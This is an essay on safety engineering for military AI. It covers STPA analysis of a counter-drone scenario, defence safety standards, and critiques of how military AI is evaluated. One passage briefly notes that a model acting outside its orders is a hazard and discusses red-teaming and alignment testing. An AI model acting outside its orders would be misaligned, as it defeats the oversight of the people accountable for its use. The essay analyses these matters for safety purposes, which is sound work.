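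The radar tracks the drone accurately and the camera takes a sharp picture. The classifier gives the label it learned from its training images. The fusion software searches its list for the drone's code, finds no match, and recommends an engagement. The operator checks the list of expected flights, but it identifies each flight by its code and the display reads "no valid code", so the operator cannot match the drone to any of them. The firing rules call for an engagement when an object has a hostile label and no valid code, so the operator authorises the shot and the interceptor destroys the drone.

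Every component met its specification and the operator followed the procedure, but the process models were wrong. The software held an old list, and the operator had no way to tell that it was old. A more accurate classifier would have made the accident slightly more likely, because it would have recognised this model of drone more often.

The scenario also defeats the interceptor's safety cut-off, which relies on the same identification signal. If the contractor loads the cut-off's codes on the same schedule, the cut-off will ignore the new signal for the same three days, even though its hardware can meet SIL 2 throughout.

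None of the four cut sets in the fault tree describes this accident, because the flight list was complete and the operator checked it. A reliability engineer could repair the tree by adding the event "codes out of date", with an estimate of how often it happens. The estimate could not be a constant chance per flight, because the danger is concentrated in the days after each change. The case for STPA is that following the feedback channels leads a team to the missing event before an aircraft is lost. Leveson and Thomas say that in comparisons STPA has found everything the older methods found and more, but they developed the method and are summarising other people's studies.

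Analysts found similar problems in a real weapon when the US Missile Defense Agency used STPA in 2005 to look for ways its ballistic missile defence might launch an interceptor inadvertently. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, illustrates some of the findings with a fictional system because she cannot publish the real control structure. Two of her examples require no component to fail. In the first, operators can choose the criteria by which the software stops treating a track as active. If they switch off all the criteria, old tracks stay active indefinitely, and an accidental "weapons free" command would enable firing with no threat in the sky. In the second, the launch station takes a moment to report that it has switched from a simulator to live interceptors, and a command meant for a test could reach a live launcher in the interval. In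 a third example, "enable" and "disable" commands travel on separate channels and can arrive in the wrong order, through either a fault or a design error.

### A constraint with an owner

The scenario at the air base leads to a new safety constraint: identification codes must not come into use until the fusion software and the interceptors have them. The constraint does not specify how engineers should achieve this. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint, because doing so can stop designers from looking for a better one.

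Someone must also be responsible for the constraint. Before the accident, the airspace office sent the codes, the contractor loaded updates on schedule, and the operator applied the firing rules. They all did their jobs, but nobody was assigned to confirm that the new codes had arrived. Leveson and colleagues describe this pattern, in which two decision-makers each think the other is taking the necessary action. They cite earlier work that suggests accidents are most likely where areas of control meet or overlap.

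The airspace office is the natural owner of this constraint because it decides when the codes change. It would need a new feedback channel, such as an automatic receipt from each device, and the authority to postpone a change until every receipt has arrived. The procurement office would have to pay for updates on demand, because the constraint is impossible to meet under a contract for scheduled updates. An outside inspector could check the result, just as one could check a failure rate, by ordering a change of codes during an exercise and seeing whether the office waits for the receipts.

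The constraint can increase the risk of H-2, because keeping the old codes in use for longer gives an enemy who has copied them more time to exploit them. The base might add a second constraint for when the change cannot wait, requiring the commander to withdraw permission to fire on that model of drone until the receipts arrive. That would leave the base exposed to hostile drones of the same model. STPA makes this conflict visible, but the commander still has to decide which risk to accept, and an estimate of how often each danger occurs would help.

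### Excluding AI from nuclear command and control

In the counter-drone example, the classifier stays in use and the rest of the system compensates for its limits. Leveson concludes, however, that designers should not use AI at all in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems a government would use to detect an attack and order or prevent a launch.

None of the false alarms of the past 50 years led to a loss, which Leveson credits mainly to very conservative engineering. To prevent accidental detonation, designers relied on simple mechanical devices, which engineers can examine thoroughly, and on three principles: isolation (barriers keep stray electricity away from the detonators), incompatibility (an accident is very unlikely to imitate the arming signal) and inoperability (parts stop working in a fire before the barriers fail). Leveson wants nuclear systems to have no unnecessary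 complexity, requirements written before design begins, and hardware instead of software wherever the hardware is easier to assure. But she does not dismiss all software. The Space Shuttle's flight software was complex for its time and had very few errors, which she attributes to disciplined development and close oversight by NASA.

AI fails her test because she sees no way, now or in the foreseeable future, to justify enough trust in it, even with new methods of analysis. She adds that AI is almost never needed, and that people adopt it because it is exciting and they expect miracles. The report presents no tests of any AI system to support this, and it treats AI as one category, although a short hand-written decision tree is far easier to inspect than a trained network. Her objection concerns the evidence for trusting a system, so better performance alone would not answer it. An opponent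 would have to show how to establish that a trained model will behave acceptably in untested situations.

Leveson demands that no component enter a nuclear system unless engineers can assure its behaviour. Separately, she calls for an analysis of the whole system, including its managers and political overseers. A classifier whose behaviour engineers could assure might still contribute to the accident with the outdated codes. Her case for excluding components without that assurance is strongest where a single error could start a nuclear war. It does not automatically apply to a base that may lose more people without the classifier than with it.

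### Safeguards beyond the model

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) extends Leveson's ideas to AI in general and argues that design choices about the model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe. One of his reasons is that training adjusts a model to score well on an objective, such as the share of correct labels. This may make a dangerous output less likely, but it cannot rule one out, and the score does not specify which situations would be dangerous or what should happen in them. Dobbe would therefore scrutinise the safeguards around the model most closely, which is also the approach in the textbook chapter on machine-learning products.

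His other main reason is that the setting can undo a property the model has by itself. Suppose developers correct a crime-prediction program so that its outputs pass a statistical test of fairness. If police officers then use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, the arrests become data for the next version, and the bias returns. No test of the original program could reveal this, because the cause is how the police use it.

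Dobbe sets out four conditions for adequate control. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to act on the process and to observe its state, and a model of how it works. A human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves. Dobbe applies the conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-classification system. By his account, the system used illegitimate inputs, took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards. At the air base, the operator can act by refusing to fire, but the display does not show the age of the code list, so the operator cannot observe a fact the decision depends on.

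A good model is not enough to make a system safe, but model quality still matters. In the fault tree, a lower false-alarm rate would prevent attacks on friendly aircraft. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) also call safety work on the model important but not sufficient. They applied STPA to a program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin injector, and image generators for storyboards. The main steps carried over to all three, but needed adapting for models whose workings are opaque or whose outputs are hard to classify. None of the three was a weapon, and the researchers were assessing their own use of the method.

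The law professor Mitt Regan also makes this case for military AI in *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), an essay published by the Lieber Institute at West Point that gives his own views, not the US Army's. He thinks diplomats have concentrated too much on weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention, when the most controversial current use is decision support. His example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza to produce lists of possible targets, which people then decide whether to strike. He reports that some observers argue that orders to hit as many targets as possible, as quickly as possible, left people less able to weigh other information. He adds that harm to civilians also depends, among other things, on the confidence level at which the software classes someone as a militant, and on whether operators can recognise when conditions no longer resemble the training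 data. Commanders and developers make some of these choices long before an analyst reviews a possible target.

Regan therefore treats the system as covering the whole life of the technology, from the decision to develop it to its retirement. He mentions the shooting-down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, when a choice made years earlier about a display contributed to a crew's mistake. He proposes sharing responsibility among the people involved at each stage, since none of them controls the whole. This is more realistic than blaming the last person to press a button, but responsibility shared so widely may end up belonging to nobody. Regan offers a framework but no procedure for assigning duties. STPA can supply such a procedure if each constraint has a named owner with the means to enforce it.

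### Whether such accidents are preventable

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better control could prevent all accidents of this kind. He developed normal accident theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog essay on the debate, quotes his verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow argued that some technologies combine interactive complexity, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, with tight coupling, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can understand and stop it. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they are bound to happen eventually. Backups may make matters worse, because each one adds complexity and can encourage people to take more risks. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applies the theory to weapons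 that choose their own targets. He argues that better design, testing and training can reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it, and that a flaw shared by all copies of a weapon could make many of them fail at once.

High-reliability theory began with organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, scholars became interested in groups that operated almost without error even though they could not learn by trial and error, because their first error might be their last. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found technical expertise, stable processes, constant attention to small problems, and a willingness to let front-line workers make decisions in a crisis. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. The researchers concluded that organisations can avoid system accidents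 by cultivating the right behaviour and attitudes.

In STAMP, design is the main means of preventing accidents. Leveson and colleagues argue, against Perrow, that complexity and coupling are engineers' choices rather than fixed features of an industry. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough space between aircraft to correct a mistake. They also note that Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most dangerous systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. They object that the high-reliability school studied unusually stable organisations, including aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. In their view, risk depends on the particular design and on how much remains uncertain, and accidents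 in a given industry are neither inevitable nor avoidable through good habits alone.

These criticisms come from a rival school, and the safety record does not settle the dispute. If an accident is certain only in the long run, decades without one cannot refute the theory. Leveson and colleagues themselves concede that the history of near misses with nuclear weapons could be evidence of either luck or robust design. Their point about design is easier to apply. The air base could loosen its coupling by reserving a corridor for friendly drones in which the defence does not fire, so that an outdated code alone could no longer cause a loss. The carrier's rule would be harder to copy, because an operator who refuses to fire may let a hostile drone through, whereas a sailor who aborts a landing usually sends the aircraft back into safe, empty air.

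## What defence standards require

American and British defence standards draw on both approaches. Engineers who follow them estimate probabilities where they can, chiefly for hardware, and must also look for hazards involving software, operators and the connections between systems. The main documents concentrate on how thoroughly developers examine the software and which official accepts the remaining risk. None sets a general limit on how often an AI component may err.

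### The process in MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, takes effect through contracts. If a contract cites the standard without specifying more, the supplier has to follow only its definitions and general requirements. The detailed analyses are optional tasks, and the buyer must name each one it wants. One task, the system-of-systems hazard analysis, covers equipment that works together but comes from separate programmes. It would suit the air base, where the accident with the outdated codes arose between the airspace office and the contractor that maintains the fusion software.

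The general requirements set out eight steps. The contractor and the programme manager, the official in charge of the purchase, begin by documenting their approach. They then identify hazards, assess the risk of each, list possible ways to reduce it, carry out the ones they choose, and check that these work. An official with the right authority must accept any remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. In the final step, which lasts for the life of the system, the programme office watches for changes in software, users or missions, and any newly discovered hazard requires a new risk acceptance.

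The standard's hazard identification step is closer in scope to Leveson's approach than to a count of failed parts, because the team has to consider hardware, software, interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the operating environment. But the standard does not prescribe a method. Its list of acronyms includes fault tree analysis and a variant of FMEA but not STPA, though a contractor could probably satisfy the general requirements with any of the three.

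Remedies have a fixed order of preference, starting with designing the hazard out. If that is not feasible, the team should alter the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe, then add safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. At the air base, a reserved corridor in which the defence cannot fire would be a design change. The interceptor's cut-off is a safety device, an alert about an old code list would be a warning, and an instruction to check the flight list is a procedure. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when a mishap could kill or maim.

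### The risk matrix and who signs

The team rates the mishap that each hazard could cause by severity and probability. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Losing a $10 million aircraft with no one aboard therefore gets the same severity rating as a pilot's death. Critical mishaps include those that could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps could make someone miss a day of work or cost at least $100,000, and anything smaller is Negligible.

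A matrix turns the two ratings into a risk level. The figures in the first column are examples from an appendix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (0.01 to 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.001 to 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.000001 to 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
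| Improbable (below 0.000001) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training or warning can justify that rating.

The risk level determines who may accept the risk. The standard leaves the details to the department's acquisition instructions. Under those instructions, the senior acquisition official of the service concerned can accept a High risk, the executive who oversees a group of programmes can accept a Serious risk, and the programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks. For High and Serious risks, a user representative equal in rank to the official who signs must also agree. Nobody in this procedure represents civilians who live near the base, although Habli would give them a say.

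The standard generally ranks representative frequency data, where they exist, above verbal judgement, so component measurements can inform the risk rating. But the rating also depends on whether the team counts per flight or per year. In the fault tree for the air base, the chance of firing at a friendly aircraft was 0.00126 per flight. If every shot kills a pilot, the mishap is Catastrophic and Occasional, and the risk is High. The SIL 2 cut-off, at the weak end of its band, would reduce the chance to 0.0000126 per flight, which is Remote, and the risk would fall to Serious. Over a year of 500 flights, however, the chance with the same cut-off is about 0.006, which is Occasional and makes the risk High again. The choice of unit therefore changes which official has to sign off on the risk, even though the equipment is the same.

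Programmes must document their numerical definitions, so a reviewer can at least see which measure the team chose. The matrix's coarseness is a harder weakness to correct. The Remote row covers a thousandfold range, so a programme could cut the chance of a deadly mishap from one in 2,000 to one in 500,000 without changing its rating. This is one reason some engineers want to replace the matrix.

### Why software gets separate treatment

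For software, the standard requires the team to start with severity and the degree of control that the software has over hazardous equipment, rather than with the probability scale. According to the text, determining how likely a single software function is to fail is "difficult at best", and the likelihood cannot be estimated from past data because most software is specific to one application. The severity and control ratings together produce a software criticality index, which determines how much analysis and testing the developers must do, with a lower index requiring more.

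| Control category | What the software does | Index if a mishap could be Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene; or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another control must complete, or supplies critical information, with redundant and independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 |
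| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they need not analyse the code, and at index 3 they need not analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work. IEC 61508 instead grades its software methods by how much a safety function must reduce risk.

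The air base's fusion software belongs in category 2 at best. It recommends engagements that a person must approve, which suggests category 3, but that category also requires redundant, independent safeguards. The base's two safeguards, the operator's check of the flight list and the interceptor's cut-off, are not independent because both rely on identification codes, and an outdated code list defeats them together. The software also directs the interceptor after the operator approves a shot, and that function belongs in category 1 if the flight is too short for anyone to abort it.

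Either way the index is 1, because a mistake could kill a pilot. If a programme persuaded its reviewers that the safeguards were independent and that category 3 therefore applied, the index would be 2 and the programme could skip the analysis of code.

A programme may also leave the required work undone, but it must then record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1 or Serious for index 2. The programme manager decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that a senior official can accept the risk without it.

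Completing the work does not produce a failure probability either. A second appendix offers a guide for judging the risk, based on how many independent interlocks or human actions would still prevent a deadly mishap after a software defect takes effect. The risk is High if none would, Serious if one would, Medium if two would and Low if three would. By this guide, software that never checks the age of its code list poses a High risk at the air base. Because only independent safeguards count, assessors need to know which ones share a weakness.

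The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives more detailed guidance on how programmes can carry out the software tasks. Sample reliability contract language from the Department of Defense (2023) includes a task for planning reliable software. The task relates the likelihood of each failure to how easily testing could reveal the defect, how rigorous the tests are, and whether any control would contain the failure. Its example failures include a function that runs in the wrong state and one that does not run when commanded. These closely resemble the unsafe control actions in STPA, so reliability and safety engineers sometimes look for the same faults under different names.

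### Fitting machine learning into the standard

Analysing code is useful when people can read a program and work out what it will do. The standard defines software as instructions and data, which arguably covers the learned weights in the air base's classifier. But an engineer who read the weights would learn only how the program multiplies numbers, not why it labels a particular aircraft as hostile.

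MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on machine learning, according to *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (2023), a talk in which Christopher Green, a system safety engineer at a US Navy research centre, gave his own views. The Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021, and its cover letter called the existing guidance "woefully lacking". It attributed this to the assumption that software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. That explanation is only partly right, because a classifier with fixed weights is usually deterministic too. The greater difficulty is that nobody can predict its output for an image they have not tried. The draft was to give AI its own criticality index and matrix, but neither was finished.

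Navy engineers had meanwhile begun to write rigour tasks for AI. Nagy, who works on system safety at the Navy's weapons centre at China Lake, developed a set of 14, which Green summarises. They cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design and coding, and testing, and which ones apply depends on how much confidence the buyer needs. Each task consists of questions for the developers to answer. Like the existing standard, the scheme grades the effort put into the software and leaves the resulting error rate to be discovered in tests.

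Green's talk also drew on both sides of the wider dispute. It reproduced Dobbe's list of lessons from Leveson and listed analyses that machine learning might make necessary, including an FMEA for data. At the air base, one row of such an FMEA might record that the training images include no friendly aircraft at dusk, and that this gap can lead to a wrong label and then to a wrong recommendation.

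Other Navy authors have proposed putting a person or an independent mechanism between a learned component and the weapon. This reduces the component's autonomy and moves it to a control category that requires less rigour. The approach fits the standard and may be the only practical option when nobody can analyse the component's code. But the lower category is justified only if the person has the time and information to catch a mistake.

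US targeting doctrine may be moving the other way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story from June 2026, describes revisions approved in April under which AI would initiate actions while people monitor them. Requiring an operator to approve every shot helps support a claim that the software belongs in category 3. If the operator can only interrupt, the software is in category 2, or in category 1 when there is no time to interrupt. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

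The Department of Defense also has a guide for unmanned systems, published in 2021 as an update to a 2007 version. It sets out precepts, which are general rules for managing, operating and designing these systems. The guide is for programme managers, designers and test managers as well as safety engineers, which is appropriate for hazards that no single group controls.

The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has adapted its risk assessment for AI. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes work on certification and on collecting and curating data, at a time when the Army wants to field new software quickly with limited resources. Army aviation engineers have also adopted STPA, which is compatible with MIL-STD-882E because the standard does not prescribe a method for finding hazards. But a team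 that uses STPA still has to rate each hazard on the standard's matrix or get approval for an alternative.

### The unfinished revision

In February 2021, a month after the Air Force drafted MIL-STD-882F, defence officials decided to set up a joint working group on the standard. The group had to consider whether the department should keep a military standard, because US law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where practical. Hales reports that the group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. The group rejected the SAE standard in December 2022. Among other faults, the standard had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to accept a risk before exposing people to it.

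The department issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E in September 2023, but it dealt mainly with civilian harm. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The working group could still recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or replacing parts of it. The Air Force would publish MIL-STD-882F only if the working group recommended a revision and the department's standardisation council approved it.

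That had apparently not happened by the middle of 2026. In September 2025, the Department of Defense still described the group as updating the standard. The Air Force (2026) cited MIL-STD-882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, and in June a commercial catalogue listed MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the current edition. More than five years after the draft, programmes that use machine learning were still adapting a standard written for conventional software.

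### Testing under Directive 3000.09

Weapons with autonomous functions must also comply with Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The air base's defence is semi-autonomous as long as the operator actually chooses each target. The directive's testing rules cover both kinds of weapon.

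Programmes must verify that hardware and software meet their specifications, validate that they serve their purpose, and test the whole system under realistic conditions. The evidence must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. It must be robust enough to limit the probability and consequences of failure. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole.

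The directive does not express "sufficient confidence" as a number, so a programme could set a maximum false-alarm rate for the classifier or rely on exercises and expert judgement. If developers change the system after its initial operational tests, they must test it again to make sure its safety features still work. At the air base, this would apply to a retrained classifier. A new list of identification codes might not trigger a retest, because a contractor could treat it as routine data rather than a change to the system.

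The Department of Defense's (2025) guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems explains that passing one test may not prove much, because small changes in input can alter a model's output and developers change configurations so often that evaluators struggle to generalise from particular results. It recommends that testers join a programme early in development.

The directive is due to change, which could alter the rules described here. They date from January 2023, the latest update as of March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary to issue a new version within 90 days and to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treated the update as still pending on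 24 July. The deadline fell on 3 September.

The CSIS paper argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, officials would assess the air base's fusion software as a weapon even before anyone connected it to an interceptor. Officials also face pressure to approve such equipment faster. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, November 2026) reports on a memo meant to reform the department's lengthy process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

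### The British safety case

Defence Standard 00-56, the British Ministry of Defence's standard on safety management, requires engineers to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. American programmes can also write a safety case, but the American standard, MIL-STD-882E, is organised around a log of hazards and the acceptance of each one.

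A safety case for the counter-drone defence might start with the claim that it is acceptably safe to operate at this base, with these friendly flights. One supporting claim would be that the defence will not engage a friendly aircraft. To support that, the engineers might claim that the classifier mislabels no more than 2 per cent of friendly aircraft, that the operator has time to check each recommendation, and that the code list is always current. Test results could support the claim about the classifier, and timed exercises could support the claim about the operator. The engineers would have no evidence for the claim about the code list until somebody built a way to confirm delivery, and the safety case would make that gap visible.

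The safety argument holds only for the setting it describes. If the base moved to an area with more civilian traffic, its engineers would have to revise the safety case even if no component changed. Component measurements count as evidence, but they need an argument that connects them to safety. Earlier editions of the standard used safety integrity levels, but in 2004 the ministry moved to broader goals, which gave contractors more freedom to choose their methods.

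British law requires those responsible for a risk to reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable, which generally means until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. A British engineer would therefore have to justify leaving out a cheap alert for old codes even if the risk already seemed tolerable. MIL-STD-882E also requires programmes to reduce risk, but within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance.

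A safety case needs reviewers who are willing to challenge it, because it can fail when its writers set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe.

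The ministry added a directive on AI, JSP 936 *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It puts into practice the ministry's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The directive covers the technology throughout its life and makes named senior officers responsible for how their organisations use it. It does not set a general error rate that a model must achieve.

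The United States may adopt something similar. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose that the Department of Defense assure AI through explicit claims and supporting evidence, much as in a safety case. They present this as a way to field useful systems quickly without overlooking critical risks. It is still a proposal, and a hurried official could accept a weak argument as easily as a weak matrix rating.

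### What the wording leaves open

The table compares the documents by their wording alone.

| Document | Figures for components | Analysis of the whole system | Left to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, general process | Uses frequency data where available | Covers interfaces, users and environment | The method of analysis and the numerical probability levels |
| MIL-STD-882E, software | Sets no failure rate | Considers the software's control and independent safeguards | Whether to finish the rigour tasks or accept the risk |
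| Directive 3000.09 | Sets no failure rate | Requires realistic tests of the whole weapon | How much confidence is sufficient |
| Defence Standard 00-56 | Admits them as evidence | Requires an argument about the system in its setting | The form of the argument and the choice of evidence |
| JSP 936 | Requires demonstrated reliability but sets no general figure | Covers the system's whole life and the people responsible for it | The thresholds |

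Defence standards do not treat component reliability as proof of safety, although programmes may do so in practice. The standards are much less specific about how to analyse a whole system. A contractor could meet the general requirements of MIL-STD-882E with an FMEA, a short list of interface hazards and the necessary signatures, and might never trace how identification codes reach the fusion software. The standards also set no strict limit on the classifier's errors. At the air base, the procurement office would have to write both the tracing and the error limit into the contract.

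## The criticism of how military AI is evaluated, and the defence reply

Critics say that programmes and their suppliers have misused the freedom that defence standards leave them, and they make two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first is that evaluators score a model by itself when they should assess it together with its data, display, operators and commanders, and the pace of the work. The second is that armed forces are demanding too little of the results, giving up strict limits on risk and accepting general tests in place of tests for a particular use.

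An armed force could answer one complaint without answering the other. In the accident with the outdated codes, a classifier that met a much stricter error limit would still have labelled the friendly drone as hostile. A careful study of how the codes reach the software would prevent that accident, but the classifier would still mislabel 2 per cent of friendly aircraft.

### Testing a model or testing an operation

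In their August 2026 essay *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that evaluations of military targeting should assess the sociotechnical system, including how quickly people must turn outputs into decisions. Shoker formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey teaches international law. They focus on decision-support systems that use large language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that generate text. Developers test these models mainly in controlled, static conditions, often to compare them with competitors' models. Such tests reveal little about how an operator will use the model when time is short and a superior is waiting. They also miss the gradual loss of skill among people who rely on a machine.

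The time available to check a target changes the task that evaluators need to test. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. At that pace, one person could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, compared with more than 3,000 hours at five minutes per target. A trial with no time limit would therefore test a different task.

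The US defence department says that in a more realistic setting, an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians and their surroundings by 97 per cent, which would turn an hour's work into less than two minutes. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the claim and that faster validation isn't necessarily accurate. To answer them, the department would have to repeat the exercise and count the mistakes that people caught and missed.

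The critics' evidence about companies' tests is stronger than their evidence about military tests, many of which are secret. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of a whole weapon, so the published rules do not rest on component scores. But the directive may not cover decision-support systems that are not connected to a weapon, which are the kind that worry the critics. They want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. This puts the burden of proof on those who hold the information, but the essay contains no test procedure or pass mark for evaluators to use.

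People inside defence share some of these concerns. Assaad's *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains* summarises a workshop that the Australian National University held with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group in June 2024. The participants, who came from defence, industry and universities, thought older practices were holding back safety work on AI, because safety assurance has traditionally treated systems as predictable and left little room for uncertainty. They wanted a broader understanding of safety that includes operators' trust. Operators may miss a system's errors if they trust it too much, or ignore it when it is right if they trust it too little.

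The Australian brief recommends a shared vocabulary of trust, a taxonomy of what different systems can do, better education, and design work that involves more disciplines. It does not recommend any tests or accuse defence of relying on component scores. Assaad defines trust as confidence in a system's reliability when people use it as intended. Even this broader approach therefore needs component measurements, because an evaluator has to know how often the classifier is wrong to tell whether the operators at the air base trust it too much.

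### Who sets the limit on risk

Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about standards builds on Chauncey Starr's view that the public should set the limit on risk. Starr distinguished risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will accept, from the risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. He also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. A planner who counts only the total would treat one person disabled for a year as equal to 365 people each disabled for a day, while someone who puts the individual first would consider the year-long disability worse.

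According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought that democracies combine these two views, while autocracies and military organisations lean towards the collective one. He also saw technical experts taking over decisions about acceptable risk as a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that this is happening with AI. Governments have not agreed on risk thresholds, so AI companies and "AI safety" organisations are choosing them, and they justify accepting more risk by pointing to a race with China.

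Starr's own method was less democratic than this suggests. *Comparative risk analysis of technological hazards (a review)* (Kates and Kasperson, 1983) traces the comparative study of technological risks to a paper he published in 1969. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) names him as the best-known user of a method that infers what risks people accept from recorded statistics rather than from surveys. But people may have lived with a danger because they did not know about it or could not avoid it. Starr also proposed figures himself, including a design target of 0.1 deaths a year per million people, a thousand times lower than his upper limit of one death a year per 10,000. His work is better support for the principle that public values should set the limit than for the claim that the public actually set it.

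The American system safety standard, which Khlaaf and Myers West describe as defining thresholds for acceptable risk, lets a senior official accept even a High risk. The United States therefore had no fixed limit to abandon for military AI, so the claim that defence is dropping established thresholds is also too broad. But the country could lose the practice of estimating a risk, writing it down and finding a named official willing to accept it.

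### Changed words and general tests

Khlaaf and Myers West object that the AI industry often uses "safety" to mean alignment and tests of a model's capabilities. They say these concern a system's aims, whereas safety engineers study the harm a system can do while pursuing its aims. They think the confusion has political effects. In a 2025 speech, the US vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and called for reliable power plants, although safety engineering helps make power plants reliable.

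The distinction between alignment testing and hazard analysis is sound, but it is drawn too sharply. A model that acted outside its orders would also be a hazard in the engineering sense, so some alignment tests belong in a hazard analysis.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar objection to the way AI companies use the term "safety case". Google DeepMind's framework for its most advanced models refers to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". They argue that this reverses the proper order, in which somebody sets a limit and engineers then argue that the system meets it. Suppose the maker of the air base's classifier measured a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent and then adopted 2 per cent as the target. The classifier could not fail, and the base would not learn whether 2 per cent was good enough.

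Their reasoning about the order holds, but the documents they criticise are company policies for releasing general-purpose models. They warn that the borrowed term could mislead military officials into approving a system, but give no example of this happening. Restoring the term's original definition would not be enough, as the Nimrod's safety case showed.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a stronger argument when they criticise general tests. They compare AI with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no test for vehicles in general. A language model's score on a set of puzzles is therefore weak evidence that the model will help a commander choose targets. They make the same criticism of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model, because testers cannot decide what counts as harmful without knowing how people will use the model.

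Even so, a general test can give an armed force a reason to reject a model. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves cite research showing that foundation models, large models trained on broad data for many purposes, perform poorly in Arabic. That is a good reason not to use one to translate intercepted calls in Gaza. But a high score in Arabic would not show that the model could handle bad phone lines, slang and soldiers in a hurry.

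Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Department of Defense set up to create a framework for evaluating foundation models. They say the task force examined general capabilities when it should have started from established safety practice. It ended with the department creating a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and the department has released few details about that unit's test methods. They argue that the department would easily have found the risks if it had followed its own standards.

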